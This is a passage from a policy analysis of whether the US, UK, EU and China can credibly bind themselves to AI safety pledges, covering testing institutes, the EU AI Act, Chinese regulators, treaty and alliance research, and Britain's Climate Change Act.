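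AISI's bigger weakness is that it cannot require developers to share anything. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. The aim was to secure American systems first, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter reason, "Because they're American companies". Anthropic had already declined once that month to submit a model, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

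Britain regained access to American models for testing after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) describes a softer American stance on international AI safety. Britain had secured the change by talking to Washington and the companies, so it could not promise a third country that it would always be able to test American models.

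A statute would help only partly. Parliament could bar developers from selling untested models in Britain, but if the American government ordered a company not to share a model, the company would face conflicting instructions. It would probably obey the American order and stay out of the British market.

In any case, Britain is not close to passing such a statute. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but the government had introduced no legislation on them, according to *AI safety*, a briefing for members of parliament (Rough, 2026). A 2026 policing act lets ministers make some AI safety regulations, mainly about illegal content, but they had not used it by October. The government will not support a backbencher's bill to ban superintelligent AI, though it is exploring narrower measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).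 For example, ministers will consider using a cyber security bill already before Parliament to improve the reporting of AI incidents and near misses (Cabinet Office, 2026, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*).

Critics of the voluntary system mostly want a more powerful body, which is not necessarily a more independent one. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, proposed a regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for release. In November a parliamentary committee listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of a power to halt a deployment. But the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) also says that decisions about acceptable risk "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable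 to Parliament". The American chief justice made much the same argument about accountability in *Slaughter*. Britain could therefore create a regulator with the power to enforce a pledge while ministers kept the right to abandon it.

Companies may also gain influence through the small group of people who understand AI. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, chairs ARIA, a public research funder. In 2026 he took a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to stay on as ARIA's chair. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the science committee called this a clear conflict of interest.

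Even a fully independent British regulator would have authority over few of the training runs that worry other governments. Google DeepMind is based in London, but American and Chinese firms make most of the leading models. Britain can contribute more by testing other countries' models than by restraining its own.

### What the European Union can enforce

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, to document the models and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents, but does not need a licence.

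The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model through its public interface, inspect the model's code, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

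In May 2026 the EU's lawmakers provisionally agreed to postpone the AI Act's requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027, or August 2028 where the AI is part of a regulated product. They did not change the timetable for general-purpose models.

The EU's AI Act is a much stronger way to enforce a deployment pledge than anything in Britain or the United States, but it is a weak limit on compute. A company that trains a model in Texas and uses it only there faces little risk of enforcement, because the Act mostly governs what developers put on the European market.

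The EU's AI Office is part of the Commission's digital department. It has no separate legal personality, and its director is a Commission official. Commissioners serve five-year terms, and the EU's treaties forbid them to take instructions from any government, so the French or German government cannot call off an investigation. Majone pointed to this protection when he explained why member states trusted the Commission more than one another's regulators.

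But the Commission also negotiates trade agreements, which gives it its own reasons to go easy on American developers. Its reluctance to suspend the data framework with the United States suggests that it might. However, in December 2025 it fined the social network X €120 million under a different digital law, despite American threats over such rules. Later that month the US government barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed that law, from entering the country.

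National authorities have a clearer duty of independence. The AI Act requires them to act "independently, impartially and without bias", and requires governments to give them adequate money and staff. Many governments missed the August 2025 deadline for naming them. Germany chose its network agency, which also regulates energy. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled that German law gave the agency too little independence from the government in setting energy rules.

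These authorities supervise AI products, while the Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models. A national authority that suspects a model developer of a breach can ask the Commission to act. A panel of independent scientists can also send the Commission a formal alert about a dangerous model. Foreign governments could learn from these alerts if the Commission published them, but the Commission decides what to do about them.

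### Party control in China

Since 2018, China's constitution has described the Communist Party's leadership as the defining feature of the country's socialism. Party bodies set policy, and ministries carry it out. A regulator that could refuse orders from the party's leaders would contradict this principle.

China's central bank shows how far delegation can go there. A 1995 law protects the People's Bank of China from interference by local governments and other departments, which can matter a good deal when a provincial governor wants cheap loans for a local factory. But the same law places the bank under the State Council, China's cabinet, which must approve its major decisions on interest rates and the money supply.

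The main AI regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, shares its staff and leadership with the office of a party commission that Xi Jinping chairs. Other ministries deal with industrial policy, research ethics, policing and computing infrastructure. Under rules that seven agencies issued in 2023, a company may have to pass a security assessment and register a generative AI service before offering it to the public. A 2024 technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, many of them about political content, and a model must give acceptable answers at least 90 percent of the time.

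China therefore has a process it could use to carry out a deployment pledge. Developers know this process well, and a ministry could add tests of cyber or biological abilities to it. The government can also act quickly on compute. In September 2025, the Cyberspace Administration told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips, according to the Financial Times. No American regulator has comparable authority over companies' domestic purchases.

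China still has no comprehensive AI law, only piecemeal legislation. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft AI law, but the 2025 plan dropped it. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added a general article supporting AI research and stronger safety supervision. The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for better laws and ethical rules on AI. In 2023, scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed a single national AI office, which would reduce the overlap between ministries but would not protect regulators from political pressure.

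### Whether China's promises are believable

One argument against relying on a Chinese pledge is China's record in Hong Kong. In a 1984 treaty with Britain, China promised the territory a high degree of autonomy for fifty years after 1997, including independent courts with the final say on appeals. In June 2020 the standing committee of China's legislature imposed a security law on Hong Kong, bypassing the local legislature. The law created a security office beyond local jurisdiction and let Hong Kong's leader choose which judges hear security cases. Britain says China is in breach of the treaty, while Beijing says the law restored order and is consistent with its promises.

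No institution in Hong Kong could stop this, and Britain had little to withhold in return. A rival that could restart its own AI programme would be in a stronger position than Britain was, but because of its own capabilities, not because of any Chinese institution.

Long tenure and central control arguably make China's promises steadier. Xi Jinping has led the Communist Party since 2012, while the US presidency has changed hands three times. A Chinese leader who expects to be in office in five years will face the consequences of a broken promise himself. Central control should also make his decisions easier to enforce.

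A Chinese breach of the Montreal Protocol, which bans chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, supports part of this. Scientists reported in 2018 that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, were rising again. A second team used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 percent of the rise to eastern China. Chinese inspectors then acted against illegal producers, and emissions had fallen sharply by 2019. The central government enforced the rule, but only after foreigners had detected the breach, so central control had not kept factories from producing the gas in secret.

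Research on military alliances is divided over whether democracies are more reliable allies. Brett Ashley Leeds, who coded what each alliance treaty required, found in 2003 that non-democracies were more likely than democracies to break them. Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch argued in 2004 that democracies are less reliable, because power passes between groups that want different things. In 2009, Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel found that a new leader with different supporters made a non-democracy more likely to abandon an alliance, but they found no such clear effect in democracies. On that evidence, a promise from Xi, who is 73 and has named no successor, is most doubtful when he leaves office.

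Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that autocrats can make believable threats if other members of the elite can see them back down and punish them for it. One-party states often meet this condition, and personal dictatorships usually don't. China's legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018. This strengthened one argument for trusting China, because it lengthened Xi's time horizon, but it weakened the argument based on elite punishment, because it suggested that few people were left who could punish him.

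A pledge to cap compute would differ from most of the promises in these studies because China could break it secretly. Neither long tenure nor a watchful elite helps much if the elite also wants the secret programme. The doubters therefore have the better argument about this kind of pledge, at least while inspection is weak.

### If only one side can delegate

An American agency could still help a US–China pledge by giving China more reason to comply. Suppose, as in the first toy calculation, that mutual restraint is worth 2 a year more to China than a race. If Beijing expects the American limit to last two more years, it loses about 4 by causing the limit to collapse. If a protected American agency leads it to expect five years, it loses about 10. With an even chance of detection, the expected loss from cheating rises from 2 to 5, so a breach worth 4 to China would no longer be worthwhile,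 even though China had not delegated any authority. This works only if the American agency has the conditional mandate discussed earlier, because China would lose nothing by cheating if the cap stayed in place regardless.

The United States would still need some substitute for an independent Chinese agency. In the earlier worked example, a breach was worth 10, but without an agency even certain detection would deter only a breach worth up to 8. China would have to make up the difference in some other way, such as by depositing chips abroad, as Patell and Guest suggest.

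In an exchange like this, China would accept more inspection while the United States relied partly on its own law. Beijing could reasonably object that *Slaughter* leaves American agencies weak too. The tools Congress still has, with an override cost guessed earlier at 2 to 6, are better than nothing but hardly justify lighter inspection of the United States. It would be simpler to inspect both countries equally and treat any American agency as an extra safeguard.

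### Whether the network of institutes could vouch for its members

The EU and nine countries, including Britain and the United States, launched an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. In 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members have tested models together and compared their methods. Some also cooperate in pairs. Britain and Australia, for example, agreed in May 2026 to share research findings, according to the AI Security Institute.

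The network has no procedure for judging whether a member is independent. Such a procedure is possible, since an alliance of national human rights institutions reviews each member roughly every five years against UN-endorsed principles that include independence from government. Members with an "A" grade can speak at the UN Human Rights Council. The alliance downgraded Hungary's institution to "B" in 2022, partly over doubts about its independence.

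The AI network's founders would struggle to pass a similar test, because Britain's institute sits in the Cabinet Office and America's in the Commerce Department. The network would have to downgrade these leading members or set a standard low enough for them to pass. The Egmont Group could insist on independence because most of its members already claimed to have it.

It could more easily vouch for particular test results. If three institutes tested the same model separately and agreed, a government that wanted a favourable answer would have to influence all three. This protection is limited because the institutes depend on the same few developers for access. Several also use Inspect, AISI's testing software, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, so they could miss the same problems. A useful first rule would require any member that lost access to a model to tell the others at once, since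 access can end quickly, as the British learned in September.

China does not belong to the network. Its closest counterpart to the network's members, the China AI Safety and Development Association, groups universities and research institutes and has no regulatory powers. Chinese scientists could join shared tests without their government accepting any judgement on its institutions. Such tests could show the US government that a Chinese laboratory measures dangerous abilities competently, but the laboratory could not vouch for models it had not been given.

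## Treaties, statutes and legislatures as other ways to bind a government

Long before independent agencies existed, governments made promises to one another by signing treaties, passing laws and giving legislatures a say in both. These methods matter more now that American presidents can dismiss most regulators, and because China has no regulator that could refuse its leaders. A determined government can escape these constraints too, but usually by different means than it would use against an agency.

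### Tying hands and paying up front

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1997), distinguishes two ways for a leader to convince other countries. Leaders can tie their hands, arranging to suffer later if they back down, usually because voters at home would object. They can also sink costs, taking on an expense now regardless of what happens later, for example by mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this also makes war more likely because they then find it harder to back down.

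Delegating to an agency mostly ties a government's hands, because setting up the agency costs little and the government faces a penalty only if it overrides the agency. In Fearon's account, leaders keep their commitments because they fear punishment by domestic audiences, but Patell and Guest doubted that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary. An agency adds obstacles, such as a notice period or a lawsuit, that work even if voters don't care.

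A sunk cost, unlike a new agency with no record, can show a rival what kind of government it is dealing with. Lisa Martin (2010) combines the two ideas in one model in *International Institutions*. A government that may be reliable or unreliable decides whether to join an institution, a partner decides whether to cooperate, and the government then keeps or breaks its word. Suppose a reliable government gains 8 from cooperation and an unreliable one gains 3. Either would gain 10 by cheating, but the institution would impose a penalty of 5.

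Cheating is then worth 5, so the reliable government keeps its word and the unreliable one does not. If joining is free, both join and the partner cannot tell them apart. If joining costs 6, the unreliable government stays out, since it would pay 6 to gain 5, while the reliable one joins and still gains 2. A fee of 4 would not keep the unreliable government out, and a fee of 9 would keep both out.

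When a government can join a treaty without giving anything up, its partner should cooperate only if the chance that the government is reliable exceeds loss/(gain + loss). For the most exposed rival in the earlier toy calculation, that threshold is 96 percent. Requiring a well-chosen sacrifice to join could convince such a rival on the first day that the chance is high enough. For AI, the sacrifice might be destroying advanced chips in front of foreign inspectors.

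But the fee cannot replace the penalty. Without the penalty, even the reliable government in the example would cheat, because 10 is more than 8. The fee also gives no information about the next president, who did not choose to pay it, whereas an override cost would apply to that president too.

Kai Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds costs that a government incurs in instalments and costs that it can later reduce by keeping its word. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of cost made promises more believable when they were high, but reducible costs helped even when they were low. A deposit of chips that the owner gets back after ten years of compliance would be a reducible cost.

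### Whether signing changes anything

Countries keep most of the treaties they sign, but perhaps only because they sign treaties that require what they already intended to do. Two studies disagree about this in the case of Article VIII of the IMF's founding treaty, which obliges members that accept it to let people obtain foreign currency to pay for imports and other current transactions. Acceptance is voluntary but permanent, and the IMF rarely punishes breaches.

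Beth Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, found that governments which had accepted the rule were much less likely to restrict payments. Simmons argued that markets enforce the rule because investors and traders avoid countries that break a public promise. Among countries that had accepted it, violations by neighbours had the largest effect. A rise of two standard deviations in violations within a region raised the chance that a country would restrict payments by 62 percentage points, while an equally large improvement in the rule of law lowered it by 45 points. Being a democracy made no detectable difference.

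Jana von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed the same data, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Countries that had accepted the rule restricted payments in 26 percent of the years observed, compared with 76 percent for the others. But the share of countries with restrictions had already fallen from 70 to 31 percent over roughly the four years before they accepted the rule, because the IMF generally urged countries to accept it only after removing their restrictions. After allowing for unmeasured reasons for acceptance, such as a government's commitment to open markets, von Stein concluded that the legal obligation had "little constraining power" of its own.

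The timing favours von Stein. A treaty that only screens would still help a rival by showing it which governments were ready to comply. But readiness can change with an election, and a government that trained a model in secret would face no market penalty. Simmons's finding about neighbours is also worrying for AI, because the United States and China would each mainly be watching the other.

### Promises after a change of leader

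Military alliances are the best-studied security promises. Leeds and Savun (2006), in *Premature Alliance Termination*, traced 304 bilateral alliances signed between 1816 and 1989. Of these, 34 percent ended because a member violated the agreement, 25 percent because the members negotiated a new one, 16 percent because the alliance had served its purpose, and 11 percent because a member lost its independence to an outside power. Alliances were more likely to end early if a member's power or domestic politics had changed since signing. Democracies were less likely to violate their alliances.

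Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009) studied alliances between 1919 and 1989 and found that new leaders with different supporters unsettle alliances mainly in non-democracies. They counted supporters as different if, for example, a party backed by trade unions had replaced one backed by business.

Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, extended the test to alliances, UN General Assembly votes, economic sanctions and trade, covering every country with more than 500,000 people from 1919 to 2018. When leaders with new supporters took office, democracies changed their alliances, UN votes and sanctions less than non-democracies did, but changed their trade policies as much.

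In the interview *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed*, Mattes (2023) gave two reasons for the steadiness of democracies' foreign policy. Democratic leaders need so many supporters that successive leaders usually share some of them, and legislatures, courts and civil servants can obstruct a leader who wants to break with existing policy. For example, a South African court ruled that the government could not leave the International Criminal Court without parliament's approval, and the country is still a member. Mattes worried that political polarisation could weaken both sources of stability. Leeds told Rice University, in *Democracies have more consistent foreign policy than nondemocracies*, that Brexit and some of President Trump's changes may be exceptions to the historical pattern.

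An AI pledge would be a security promise, but its domestic politics might look more like those of trade. Mattes chose trade because it creates clear winners and losers at home, and a cap on computing power would too, since it would cost a few very rich companies a great deal. If the politics are similar, the trade finding suggests that democracies may be no steadier on AI than other countries.

The alliance record also looks worse in wartime. Martin cites Leeds's finding that allies fail to honour their commitments in about 25 percent of cases when war comes. Gartzke and Gleditsch reached a less favourable view of democracies in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004), partly because they tested whether allies joined the fighting instead of how long alliances lasted. A compute pledge is also tested most in an emergency, so their measure is probably more relevant.

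International promises may be firmer if legislatures take part early. In *Democratic Commitments* (2000), Martin argued that presidents cannot escape Congress by calling a treaty an executive agreement, because they usually need Congress to carry out the promise. She cited American food aid, where attempts at long-term commitments failed without congressional support, and Denmark, whose parliament joins negotiations over European law early and which has a good record of implementing that law. Alm and Burkhart, reviewing the book, found its historical cases stronger than its statistics, which relied largely on data from earlier studies.

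### What an American president can undo alone

An American promise to a foreign government can take several forms. A treaty in the constitutional sense needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. An executive agreement rests on the president's own powers or on an earlier act of Congress. A political commitment has no legal force. A statute can oblige the government to keep such a promise, though it is not itself a promise to foreigners.

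The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was a political commitment. During the negotiations, 47 Republican senators published a letter warning Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen." Congress left its sanctions laws in force and let the president waive them for a few months at a time, so in May 2018 Trump could leave by ending the waivers. Iran kept to the agreement's limits for about another year. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, although the limit was 3.67 percent.

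President Obama joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016 without asking the Senate. Leaving Paris took longer than leaving the Iran deal, because no country could give notice in the first three years and withdrawal took effect a year after notice. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States was leaving, but it formally remained a member until November 2020. The delay changed little, since he said on the day of the announcement that the country would "cease all implementation" at once. President Biden rejoined within weeks of taking office in 2021. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the second withdrawal took effect a year later.

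The United States can join a treaty only with the Senate's consent, which is hard to get, but presidents have been able to leave treaties without it. President George W. Bush withdrew from the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, after six months' notice and without a vote. When President Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court declined in 1979 to decide whether he needed the Senate's consent. A 2019 law required the executive to notify Congress 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed members to fly unarmed surveillance flights over one another's territory. The Trump administration gave that notice in May 2020 without waiting the 120 days. A 2023 law forbids a president to leave NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, but no president has yet tested it.

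A statute is harder to remove. In 2017 Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress and had promised for years to repeal the 2010 health insurance law, but their repeal bill fell one vote short in the Senate. However, millions of voters had insurance because of that law, and a compute cap would have no such beneficiaries. A president can also leave a statute in place without enforcing it, as Trump did with the TikTok ban.

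### Britain's Climate Change Act

Britain has bound successive governments by law to an emissions target they might prefer to miss. The Climate Change Act 2008 required ministers to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 80 percent from 1990 levels by 2050, and in 2019 Parliament raised the target to net zero. Parliament also approves five-year caps on emissions, called carbon budgets, about twelve years ahead. The independent Climate Change Committee recommends each budget and reports on progress every year. It cannot issue orders, but the government must reply to its reports and explain why if it sets a different budget from the one recommended.

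Britain met the first three budgets, which ran from 2008 to 2022, and beat the third by about 15 percent. The pandemic and the recession after the 2008 financial crisis made this easier. By 2024 emissions were about half their 1990 level, mainly because the country had stopped burning coal for electricity. But the committee warned repeatedly that existing policies would not meet the later budgets.

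Campaigners raised those doubts in court. In July 2022 the High Court ruled that the government's net zero strategy was unlawful, partly because officials had not told the minister how much each policy would contribute. Ministers wrote a new plan, and in May 2024 the court ruled that it was unlawful too, because the minister had approved it on the assumption that every policy would work in full. The government published a third plan in October 2025. The judges made ministers show their calculations but did not order them to cut emissions.

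Governments have also weakened climate policies without amending the Act. In 2023 Rishi Sunak postponed a ban on new petrol and diesel cars from 2030 to 2035 while keeping the 2050 target. After the committee's chair left that year, an interim chair led it for about two years.

The Act passed with a handful of votes against it, and the main parties supported it for more than fifteen years. That ended in October 2025, when Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, promised to repeal it. Theresa May, the Conservative prime minister who had adopted the net zero target, called this a "catastrophic mistake." Reform UK, which was then leading in the polls, also wanted to abandon net zero. A future government could repeal the Act with only a majority in the House of Commons. The House of Lords could delay repeal by about a year, but by convention it does not block bills promised in the winning party's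 manifesto.

The Act is good evidence that a numerical target in law, monitored by an expert committee, can steer governments of different parties when they would gain only modestly from breaking the promise. But the country's emissions figures are public and updated each year. A similar committee for AI would have no such figures unless the law gave it access to developers' records.

### Combining the devices with an agency

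The table compares what it would take to undo each device. The last row covers an agency whose head the president can dismiss, since Congress probably can no longer prevent that.

| Device | Who must agree to undo it | How quickly | How publicly | View inside AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US political commitment or executive agreement | Usually the president alone | A day, unless the text requires notice | Usually by announcement | None |
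| US treaty | In practice, the president | Often six months or a year after notice | Formal notice to the other members | Only if it admits inspectors |
| US statute | Both houses and the president | Months or years to repeal, a day to stop enforcing | Recorded votes, though non-enforcement can be quiet | None by itself |
| British act with an advisory committee | A majority in the Commons | Months, or longer if the Lords resist | Debates and votes | Only what companies or ministers publish |
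| US licensing agency | The president to replace its head, Congress to abolish it | A day for a dismissal, months to change its rules | A dismissal is public, but private pressure may not be | Yes, through licences and inspections |

Adding commitment devices helps most when different people control them. A president could withdraw from a treaty and dismiss the head of an agency at the same time, and would face much of the criticism only once. Repealing a cap written into a statute would also require a vote in Congress. Suppose a rival sees a one in ten chance each year that a president will want to end the cap, and expects Congress to agree in one such case out of three. The yearly chance of repeal falls from 10 percent to about 3 percent, below the 4 percent that the most exposed government could accept. This resembles the finding that independent central banks do better where several veto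 players want different things. The statute doesn't provide this protection if the president stops enforcing the cap.

A treaty and a statute would each make up for the other's main weakness. The Paris withdrawal formally took more than three years, but no domestic law required Trump to keep cutting emissions in the meantime. If a statute kept an AI cap in force until the treaty's notice period ended, the rival would have that time to restart its own programme. The treaty would give the rival a right to formal notice and to inspections, which an ordinary statute does not. The statute would still need the conditional trigger discussed earlier.

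The agency would mainly contribute information to such a package. Campaigners won in the British courts because the Climate Change Act forced ministers to produce plans that judges could examine. A developer's competitor or a state attorney general who wanted to enforce an AI cap would need to know how large a training run was, and without an agency only the developer might know. Congress could require the agency to send its findings to a bipartisan committee and the president at the same time. Legislators who had voted for the treaty would then learn of a breach without relying on the White House.

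In its first years the agency would have few refusals to show a rival, so the government could start by depositing something valuable, such as chips. Hardware locks could prevent training during the notice period, when a withdrawing government would be most tempted to start early. The locks would need to last for the whole period, which is another reason to keep it to a few months.
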